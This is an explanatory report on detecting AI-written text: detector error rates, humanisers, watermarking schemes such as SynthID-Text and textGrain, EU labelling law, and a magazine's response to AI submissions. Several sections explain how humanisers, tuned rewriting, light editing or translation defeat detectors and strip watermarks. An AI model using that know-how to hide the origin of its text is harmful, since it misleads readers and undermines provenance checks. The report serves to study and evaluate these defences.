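In 2025 and 2026 the best commercial detectors made very few mistakes on writing from before ChatGPT or on AI writing that nobody had tried to disguise. They did worse on AI text that imitated a particular author. For text that a person wrote and an AI revised, the results depended largely on whom the researchers counted as the author.

### Error rates by length

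In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, ranging from product reviews to extracts from novels, and had four AI models each write a counterpart of similar length for every text. For each text length, the table gives the highest error rate in any genre. For missed AI text, this is also the highest rate across the four models.

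| Average length | Pangram: wrongly flagged | Pangram: missed | GPTZero: wrongly flagged | GPTZero: missed | Originality.ai: wrongly flagged | Originality.ai: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790–970 words (résumés, novels) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 200–460 words (blogs, news) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 80–130 words (reviews) | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
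| Under 50 words | 2.5% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 20% | – | – |

The last row leaves out news because there seem to have been only nine news texts per model. That row has no figures for Originality.ai, which did not score some very short texts. The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending on genre.

These rates somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy because, except in the last row, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that worked best on the texts they were testing. When they used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, Originality.ai missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed at most 2.7% of any model's text.

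### A fixed limit on false accusations

A score of 0.5 can mean something different in each detector, so comparing them all at the same threshold isn't fair. Jabarian and Imas suggest starting from a "policy cap", a fixed limit on the false-positive rate. A school might accept wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of human essays. It would run each detector on essays it knows to be human, set each threshold to stay within that limit, and then compare how much AI text each detector misses.

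| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed at a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

The ranges cover the four AI models. GPTZero fails at the 0.5% cap because it wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human texts, or about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It had probably given those texts its highest scores, so it could stay below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. A school that could accept a 1% cap would find GPTZero almost as good as Pangram.

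A cap holds only for the kind of writing used to set it, so a school needs its own collection of human essays. Isley and colleagues had one because their admissions essays included some from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants from before the release, and Pangram from 0.3%. Each applicant had submitted at least five essays, so the rates per essay were lower. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants. But GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold when they also counted its less confident verdicts and its "mixed" label for partly AI-written texts.

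### AI text that imitates an author

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 published authors, all written before 2022. Three leading AI models each wrote two passages per author, one in the author's style and one on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words, for a total of 297 passages of each kind.

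| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed: scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

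Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a recognisable style. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific imitations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the sample had only 33. Most of Originality.ai's false positives were in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages.

Pangram and GPTZero each had no false positives in 495 passages, but their true false-positive rates could still be about 0.6%, or higher because the passages came from only 99 people. The number of misses depends on how one counts "mixed" verdicts. Epoch AI counted them as misses because an AI had written the whole passage. Counting them as detections would lower the share of imitations missed from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero.

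### Why a study of abstracts looks so much worse

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013–15 and the rest from 2023–25. An AI model revised each abstract and also wrote a new one from the full article. The researchers then ran the texts through a humaniser, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

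| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| AI revisions of 2013–15 abstracts | 64% | 38% |
| AI revisions of 2023–25 abstracts | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI text after the humaniser | 2–3% | 4% |

Pangram's results on old human abstracts and on new AI ones fit the other tests well. The studies seem to disagree about the revised abstracts, mostly over how to label them. Karr and colleagues treat the revisions as a stand-in for editing that many institutions allow, so they see a flag as a risk of false accusation. But they had asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. If the AI counts as the author of the new wording, Pangram's 64% is a detection rate, and its error is the 36% it missed. The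 threshold matters much less here, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of recent revisions that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts from 2023–25 and 27% of the theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long and academic words, but they measured this on originals and AI versions together. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–15 in any field, so academic style alone is unlikely to explain the recent flags. Some of the recent authors probably used AI, though nobody can check.

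The studies conflict on how well detectors catch humanised text. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas put their AI texts through a humaniser, and Pangram missed at most 5% of the results in any genre. Originality.ai missed up to 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. But a later version of Pangram missed nearly all the humanised texts when Karr and colleagues tested it with another genre and another humaniser.

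*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports that the humaniser in the abstracts study did far worse on a public leaderboard in October 2026. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11 tools tested. The leaderboard used essays, emails and blog posts, and the detectors may have changed since the earlier study. An evasion rate therefore applies to a particular humaniser, detector, kind of text and time. Jabarian and Imas expected their own results to go out of date and called for routine public audits like the stress tests regulators run on banks.

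### Why detectors need constant retraining

A detector that works well on older AI models can miss much of the text from a newly released one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that Pangram recognised only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram did much better after an update in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their abstracts were unlike Pangram's texts in length or style.

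Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found the same weakness in detectors they trained themselves. The best were almost perfect on familiar kinds of text, but none stayed reliable when both the AI model and the subject matter changed.

Human writing changes too, and this may be the harder problem in the long run. Developers can always generate text from a new model, but they can't be sure that anything published since 2022 was written by a person. Ren and colleagues estimated the effect by pretending that AI writing had become common after 2010. They trained a small detector on abstracts from that year and tested it on later ones. Its false-positive rate on single sentences rose from 14% for abstracts from 2010 to 27% for those from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A large commercial detector trained on many kinds of writing should lose accuracy more slowly. Still, its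 makers may eventually have to pay people to write new examples and find a way to check that they don't use AI.

Makers of spam filters can retrain them on what recipients report, but a teacher who submits an essay to a detector usually doesn't know whether AI wrote it, so the detector's makers learn little from the texts they receive.

AI-written text can also be tuned to evade a detector. When Ren and colleagues produced abstracts tuned to evade Pangram, its detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They propose a detector that adapts to each new batch of unlabeled texts by looking for a group that resemble one another and differ from known human writing. It caught 93% of the AI text tuned to evade Pangram. This method could suit a conference with thousands of submissions, but not a teacher with a single essay, because it needs a batch of texts to compare.

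General-purpose AI models may make some of this retraining unnecessary. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested such models on a sample of 860 documents in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). Accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test on documents from 24 benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the 12 researchers works for Pangram.

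Those rates imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.97 between the human and AI texts in these benchmarks, so they don't support the prediction that better models must make detection fail. Some of the models' training data may have included the benchmarks, but accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on stories too recent to have been included. But most of the benchmarks compare human texts with fully AI-written ones, so the results are weak evidence about humanised text.

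Detection is also getting cheaper, including for anyone who wants to test a text before submitting it. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price.

### What humanisers do to the facts

Humanisers have become an established business. Two public leaderboards compare 11 to 14 of them every month. They score how often the output passes as human and how closely its general meaning matches the original, but not whether it preserves particular facts.

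Wang and colleagues tested whether the 11 commercial tools in the October 2026 round of one leaderboard preserved details when rewriting AI-written text. Their program checked whether each number, name and passage in quotation marks in the original reappeared in the rewritten version. Twenty originals contained such details, and each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of them. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases, where rewording does little harm. When only numbers and names are counted, the tools altered 11% to 58% of the documents, and ten of the 11 altered at least 20%.

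A second AI system audited the program and judged that about one in six of the changes the program reported were not real. The program also missed some errors, such as when advice to rest for two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. With only 20 documents per tool, the differences between tools are unreliable.

The tools that evaded detectors best tended to do more damage to the text, perhaps because they change more of it, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. The two tools that were worst at evading detectors still altered details in 55% and 45% of the documents, so a writer can end up with a less accurate text that still gets flagged.

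Spammers faced a similar trade-off when toning down an advertisement to pass a filter also made it sell less. How much the damage matters depends on the reader. A wrong date may not matter to someone filling a website with thousands of pages, but it matters more to a student whose teacher checks the figures.

A general-purpose model can also detect some humanised text. Wang and colleagues asked one whether a person or an AI had written passages based on American government documents. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the humanised passages, compared with 0.65–0.69 for four freely available detectors. But at its ordinary threshold it also classified 24% of the human originals as AI, a false positive rate far too high to justify accusing anyone.

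### When a person and an AI write together

Much AI use produces text written partly by a person and partly by AI, and researchers don't agree on what a detector should report for such text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) describes five definitions of AI-generated text already in use and adds two more. For example, a student might hand in an essay of 20 equally long sentences, of which the student wrote 14 and the AI wrote six, four by rewording the student's drafts and two from scratch.

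| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag the essay if AI wrote any of it | The essay is AI-written |
| Flag the essay if AI wrote at least half | The essay is human |
| Flag every sentence that AI wrote | Six sentences are AI-written |
| Flag only sentences where the student asked for new content | Two sentences are AI-written |

Each of the four results is correct under its own rule. Dycke and colleagues found that studies that classify whole documents often don't state how much AI text is enough to count a document as AI-written, so their error rates may not be comparable.

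Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of part of their comparison because its threshold for AI involvement differs from theirs. Their benchmarks count a text as AI prose after any AI edit, and the lightest edits in one benchmark changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after more extensive editing. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified the prose of 81% of the texts that combined a person's ideas with AI wording, and 97% of those written entirely by AI.

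Different kinds of detector may also classify the same edited text in opposite ways. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, set freely available detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The two best, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91% and 94% of unedited AI texts, but only 31% and 15% of human texts that an AI had rewritten. When an AI rewrote its own text, they still caught 78% and 83%. Some trace of the original human writing apparently survives an AI rewrite and affects these detectors. Pangram, by contrast, flagged most of the revised abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues.

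A person can also take ideas from an AI and put them into their own words. A detector that judges wording should pass the result, but a teacher who set an essay to see how students think might object to this more than to AI polishing. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these texts, and a detector trained for the purpose did so in 68%. The sample seems to have included only about 50 such texts, all stories.

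Some researchers want to classify text more finely than as human or AI. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) proposes four levels of AI involvement. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) describes a method that classifies each token separately. The method's lead over detectors trained on artificial mixtures of human and AI text was larger on essays and stories that volunteers had written with an AI's help. To collect more realistic examples, Dycke and colleagues recorded every edit and AI request while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts.

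Such records show what a student asked an AI to do, which the finished text does not. A university needs this information if it lets students use AI to correct their grammar but not to write their answers. Two students could hand in the same paragraph, one after asking an AI to correct a draft and the other after asking it for an answer. A detector given only the paragraph cannot distinguish the two cases.

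## Watermarks in AI text, 2022 to 2026: from proposal to legal duty

Unlike outside detector makers, a company that runs a language model can put a watermark into the model's word choices and test for it later with a secret key. Researchers worked out the main designs between 2022 and 2024. Google began marking text from its chatbot Gemini in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic waited until 2026, when EU law required AI companies to mark their text.

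### Replacing chance with a key

A language model normally draws each word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing this draw with one that looks random but can be repeated by anyone with a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares the idea to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players wouldn't notice a difference, but someone who knew pi could tell from a record of the moves that they came from pi.

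In Aaronson's method, the key and the last few words together give every possible next word a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a word, the program picks the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p).

Suppose the model is continuing "The weather today was cold and", with a probability of 0.6 for "grey" and 0.4 for "overcast". If the key gives "grey" 0.5 and "overcast" 0.9, the values are 0.31 and 0.77, and the program picks "overcast". The key gives different numbers after other words, and over many such choices the program picks "overcast" 40% of the time, as it would by sampling at random from the model's probabilities.

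To test a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate r for each word and adds up −ln(1 − r). It doesn't need the model or the user's question. Each word adds 1 on average in unmarked text, and more in marked text, because the model was more likely to choose words with a high r. If the model always had two equally likely words to choose from, the average would be 1.5. A hundred such words would score about 150, five standard deviations above the 100 expected from unmarked text. If only one word is possible, the model chooses it whatever its r is, so it provides no evidence.

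### Counting favoured words

In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a watermarking method. At each step, the program uses a key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. It raises the model's scores for the favoured words by a fixed amount, then draws the next word at random as usual. The detector only has to count the favoured words.

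If a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured and the boost doubles the odds of drawing a favoured word, favoured words make up 40% of the text instead of 25% where the model has plenty of choice. The boost has little effect where the model has almost no choice. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word "Principia", and only "Mathematica" is right as the next word.

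The detector compares the number of favoured tokens with the number that chance would produce:

z = (f − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, f is how many of them are favoured, and γ is the share expected by chance. In a passage of 200 tokens with a γ of 0.25, chance would produce about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 80, z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or 4.9. Only about two in a million unmarked passages would contain 80 or more.

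The provider can therefore calculate the false-positive rate in advance, whereas makers of detectors that need no key have to estimate theirs from samples of human writing. The provider can also set a very strict threshold if the texts are long enough. In this example, flagging every passage with at least 65 favoured tokens gives a false-positive rate of about 1% and catches about 99% of marked passages. Raising the threshold to 82 reduces false positives to fewer than one in a million but catches only about 41% of marked passages. With 800 tokens, an equally strict threshold would catch practically all of them. Real text gives worse results because at many points only a few words fit.

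The boost also distorts the model's probabilities slightly, which usually raises perplexity a little. Aaronson's method does not change the probabilities for any single answer.

### How editing weakens the mark

Both designs combine the key with the words before each choice. The AI educator Sebastian Raschka describes these words as a window of previous tokens that helps determine the scores for the next one. A provider could instead use one fixed list of favoured words for all text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that a fixed list survives editing better but is easier for outsiders to work out.

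When someone changes a word, the detector loses the evidence from that word and also from the words that follow it, because it now calculates the wrong lists for them. With a window of w tokens, a token still counts only if it and the w tokens before it are unchanged. If a share e of the tokens changes at random, the share that still counts is

(1 − e)^(w + 1).

The table applies this to the 200-token passage after a quarter of its tokens have changed, with a threshold of 65 favoured tokens.

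| Favoured words depend on | Tokens that still count | Average favoured tokens | Average z | Passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any edits) | 200 | 80 | 4.9 | 99% |
| Nothing but the key | 150 | 73 | 3.7 | 88% |
| The preceding token | 113 | 67 | 2.8 | 64% |
| The preceding four tokens | 47 | 57 | 1.2 | 13% |

Real edits tend to cluster in a few sentences and leave others untouched, so the loss would usually be smaller than this. Longer texts are also easier to detect, since z doubles when length quadruples. Even with the edits in the last row, an 800-token text would have an average z of 2.3, and the detector would catch about half of such texts.

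### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text, the method that Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, picks each token with a small tournament:

1. The program draws several candidates for the next token using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a score for every round.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. Chance settles ties.
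4. The overall winner becomes the next token.

The detector recalculates the scores for every token and averages them. Suppose the scores are 0 or 1, there is a single round, and the model has two equally likely words. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and the average score is 0.5. When they differ, the winner scores 1 in three cases out of four. The overall average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. Adding rounds makes the mark stronger.

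In its standard setting, the tournament leaves the probabilities for a single answer unchanged. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google ran the test itself and reported only totals, but the result matches the mathematical prediction.

Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection using Google's published code on two downloadable models, Gemma and Llama. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token passages. On computer code it did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models. Code leaves the model few free choices, and most of the samples were short. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

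These percentages may understate how well Google can detect watermarked text from Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector, which averages the scores, but Google's published code also includes a trained one. Their models and settings may also differ from Gemini's.

### Whether anyone can make a permanent mark

In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can survive every attack without lowering the quality of the text. The proof assumes that an attacker can judge whether a rewritten text is as good as the original, and can make changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality. It also assumes that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. The attacker can then end up with what is practically a random choice from all the good answers to the question. A detector that still flagged the result would have to flag many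 unmarked answers as well.

The theorem applies to every watermark design, including future ones. Whether it matters in practice depends on how well its assumptions fit. An attacker who has an unmarked model as good as the marked one doesn't need to remove the watermark. Zhang and colleagues argued that judging a text is easier than writing it, so an attacker with a weaker model could still satisfy the assumptions. The assumptions fit a short answer better than a long technical report, where an attacker may not notice when a change introduces a mistake. The commercial humanisers that Wang and colleagues tested often made such mistakes.

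In 2024, by contrast, the cryptographer Miranda Christ and colleagues described a watermark built into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and proved that an attacker can't remove it without ruining the model. The proof assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of what good text looks like. It is compatible with the earlier theorem, which assumes a different attacker. Neither theorem gives the share of watermarked essays that a university would catch.

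### Signed files and stored answers

A provider can also record where a text came from without changing any words. Under C2PA, a standard that camera makers and software companies use, the program that creates a file attaches a signed record containing a description of how the file was made and a hash of its contents. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, much as mail servers do with DKIM, and the check fails if someone has altered the contents.

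Ordinary writing can't match the signature in signed metadata by accident. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives this as an advantage over watermarks, because even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when there is a lot of text to check. But the metadata is attached to the file rather than the words, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a document into an email. Images can also lose their metadata, for example through a screenshot or a change of format, so OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images.

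Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues suggested in 2023 that providers keep a copy of everything their models write. A school could then submit an essay, and the provider would search its records for an answer with nearly the same meaning. Rewording is less of a problem because the search compares meanings, not words. In a test with 15 million stored answers, it found 80–97% of reworded answers and wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

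A real provider would have to search many more answers than that. The larger the collection, the more likely it is to contain an answer that happens to resemble a student's essay, especially when thousands of students answer the same question. Providers would also have to keep conversations that users may want deleted. And if a student asks a chatbot to correct an essay, the provider's records will contain a near copy of the student's own work.

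### OpenAI holds back

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but didn't release it. In August that year it said the method was highly accurate and could withstand local changes, but was much weaker against wholesale rewriting. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These people would have used AI, unlike the TOEFL writers in the study by Liang and colleagues.

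OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait. If only one company marks its text, users who don't want a mark can switch to a competitor. Email authentication had a similar problem until Google, Yahoo and Microsoft required it from bulk senders. For AI text, the pressure to adopt marking came from the European Union.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the EU to make its output identifiable by machines, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market got an extension until 2 December, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). The law also allows techniques other than watermarks. Adobe lists metadata, logging and fingerprints among them, so a provider could presumably rely partly on a search of stored answers.

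A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply. Regulators will judge signatories mainly by whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November. Only 103 of the 266 signed the section for AI providers. Most of the others are businesses and public bodies that use AI, such as advertising agencies and newspapers.

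The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The November list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed still have the legal duty if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

### A worldwide mark for Claude

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, using a version of SynthID-Text. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic applied the mark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the mark is present even when customers use Claude through another company's cloud service. Anthropic has since extended it to older models but warns that text from six of them may not carry it reliably.

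The mark shows which words Claude chose, which isn't the same as who wrote the text. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. An essay carries no mark if the student takes the argument from Claude but puts it into new words.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude also marks text it has only proofread, which the law exempts. Anthropic answers that a proofread text contains few words chosen by Claude, perhaps too few for the detector to find. A short proofread email may therefore go undetected, but a long report with many corrections is at greater risk of being flagged, because each word Claude picks adds evidence.

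### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex mark text by default only for users in the EU, with the rollout taking several weeks. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

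With Aaronson's method, the same question tends to get the same answer because the key determines every word choice. textGrain limits the key's influence on each choice and leaves the rest to chance, so answers can vary. It divides the vocabulary into blocks, uses the key to score them, and makes words from high-scoring blocks more likely. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps its original probability.

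textGrain's mark is harder to find after editing than Aaronson's, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) prove in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model's most likely next word has a probability of about 90% at every step. A good enough detector could find Aaronson's mark if only about 3% of the tokens still carried it, but textGrain's would have to survive in about 10%. These percentages come from formulas for very long texts that leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing the two methods than for predicting results. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee traced the loss of detectability to the way textGrain is built, not to its extra variety. They constructed a simple method that keeps just as much randomness but remains detectable where textGrain doesn't. OpenAI might therefore be able to reduce the loss without making answers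 more repetitive.

The published detection rates assume a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Text from OpenAI's models | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), psychology | about 80% |
| 400 tokens (about 300 words), psychology | about 95% |
| After a quarter of the words have changed | 17% |

Rijo (2026) reports these figures in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* and adds that detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. A typical student essay is much longer than 300 words, so OpenAI could probably detect nearly all watermarked essays that students hand in unchanged. The 17% detection rate is more worrying for schools, because a student who changes one word in four may not be trying to hide anything.

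textGrain's detection rates for unedited text look much better than the 39% and 56–59% that Nemecek and colleagues found for SynthID-Text at the same lengths, but the tests used different models, topics and detectors. OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. All the detection rates for textGrain come from OpenAI, whereas outside researchers have tested SynthID-Text.

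### How users reacted

Anthropic's announcement set off a much larger protest than Google's had, even though Gemini had been marking text for two years. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) noted the inconsistency. Within days, thousands of people had joined the online discussion, and the business press reported that some were cancelling their subscriptions. A program meant to remove the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub in a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

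Light editing usually leaves enough of a watermark to detect in a long text, while a complete rewrite or a translation by another system removes it. Nemecek and colleagues report that users objected to the mark as useless because anyone could remove it, and also as dangerous because nobody could, but both objections go too far.

The most common complaint was that watermarking would make Claude write worse code. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on 364 programming problems. Gemma's programs passed 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's passed 60.7% of the time with it and 63.8% without it, a small drop that was unlikely to be due to chance. On ordinary prose, turning on the watermark made no more difference than running the model a second time. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that other experts also rejected the claim that watermarks make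 AI writing worse. But Nemecek and colleagues tested freely available models, and nobody outside Anthropic can compare marked and unmarked text from Claude.

The fear of surveillance is harder to dismiss, because a company could give each customer a separate key and identify which customer generated a text by checking which key fits. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user, and SynthID-Text as published doesn't either. But outsiders can't tell whether a company uses separate keys, so users have to rely on its word. Nemecek and colleagues recommend letting independent auditors inspect how companies manage their keys.

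### Who can check for a mark

Most people who receive a text can't test it for a watermark. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, which must apply for access. Companies can also use it to check Claude's output for their own legal compliance. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations to admit. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, suggests that a newsroom might qualify. OpenAI's detector shows only whether it has found a mark, and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation.

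OpenAI said it limited access to its detector because the tool could miss marks or produce false positives. Limits also prevent people from testing a text repeatedly until it passes, as spammers once did with Hotmail's filter. But they leave readers unable to check for a mark that the law requires. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

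Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the provider can create, so providers who keep detection private do so partly by choice. But publishing a key would help evaders as much as teachers. A detector that limits how many texts each user can check might be a reasonable compromise.

Each provider uses its own key, and no shared service checks for all of them, so even a university with access to every detector would have to run each one separately. If it ran human-written essays through five detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, about 5% of the essays would get at least one false flag. To keep the total at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.2%, and would therefore miss more AI text. A student could challenge a false flag only through the company that runs the detector.

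### Models that don't leave a mark

A watermark in the word choices works only if whoever runs the model applies it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it controls how the program picks each word. They can add a mark with Google's published code, but someone who wants to pass off AI text as their own has no reason to. Christ and colleagues designed a watermark for this situation by placing it in the model's weights, so it stays with the model when people download it. A provider could build such a mark into future models, but this wouldn't affect the unmarked ones people have already downloaded.

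Finding no watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, that 60% of those come from models that leave a mark, and that the detectors find 90% of the marks. They catch 540 AI essays and miss 460. If they also wrongly flag 1% of the human essays, 90 of their 630 flags are wrong, or about one in seven. Among the 9,370 essays without a flag, 460 are AI-written, so finding no mark lowers the chance that AI wrote an essay from 10% to about 5%.

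## How publishers, conferences and schools limit AI text without detecting it, 2023 to 2026

Magazines and conferences have a limited number of people to read submissions, and a language model can produce stories and papers faster than they can read them. Since neither a text's wording nor the lack of a watermark proves who wrote it, many institutions have turned to methods used against spam and fake reviews. They make submitting harder, ask who the sender is, or ask to see how the work was written. These methods also keep out some people who wrote their work themselves.

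### A magazine, a bookshop and a bug bounty

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, takes stories from anyone at any time of year. Its editor, Neil Clarke, used to find about ten plagiarised or reworked stories a month, according to Newser's *Sci-Fi Publisher Overwhelmed With AI Submissions* (2023). After ChatGPT came out, he rejected about 120 such submissions in January 2023 and banned the people who sent them. He issued more than 500 bans in the first 20 days of February and then closed submissions.

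The magazine pays 12 cents a word, so even a 1,000-word story earns $120. Willison, in *A Concerning Trend*, quotes Clarke as saying that magazines that pay well and never close to submissions seemed to suffer most. But hardly any of the AI stories had a chance of selling. Fortune (2023) reported that Clarke thought people were trying a "side hustle" they had heard about. That makes the problem harder to stop than email spam, because a spammer knows what the last million messages earned and gives up if it was too little, while a beginner who sends one story on bad advice has no such record.

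A submission fee would have deterred many of them, but Clarke ruled it out because it would also drive away too many honest writers. If one story in 200 sells for $600, the average submission earns $3, and a one-dollar fee would take a third of that. He also rejected identity checks, because they cost too much and didn't work in some countries. Another option was to admit only writers who had submitted before, but he rejected that because it would have shut out newcomers.

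Clarke explained in MetaStellar's *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam, temporary stops accepting submissions* that the magazine couldn't stay closed for long because it keeps few stories in reserve. It reopened within weeks, with a screening system whose details Clarke keeps secret. Clarkesworld had gone back to detection, but an editor can tolerate mistakes that a teacher can't. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counts 14,805 submissions for the year, excluding those that led to bans. Monthly submissions rose by about 130 from 2024, as did the monthly number of stories he suspected but couldn't prove were AI-assisted. He rejects these and checks the author's later stories more closely. Some may be honest stories translated with AI, so the policy probably does the most harm to people who don't write in English.

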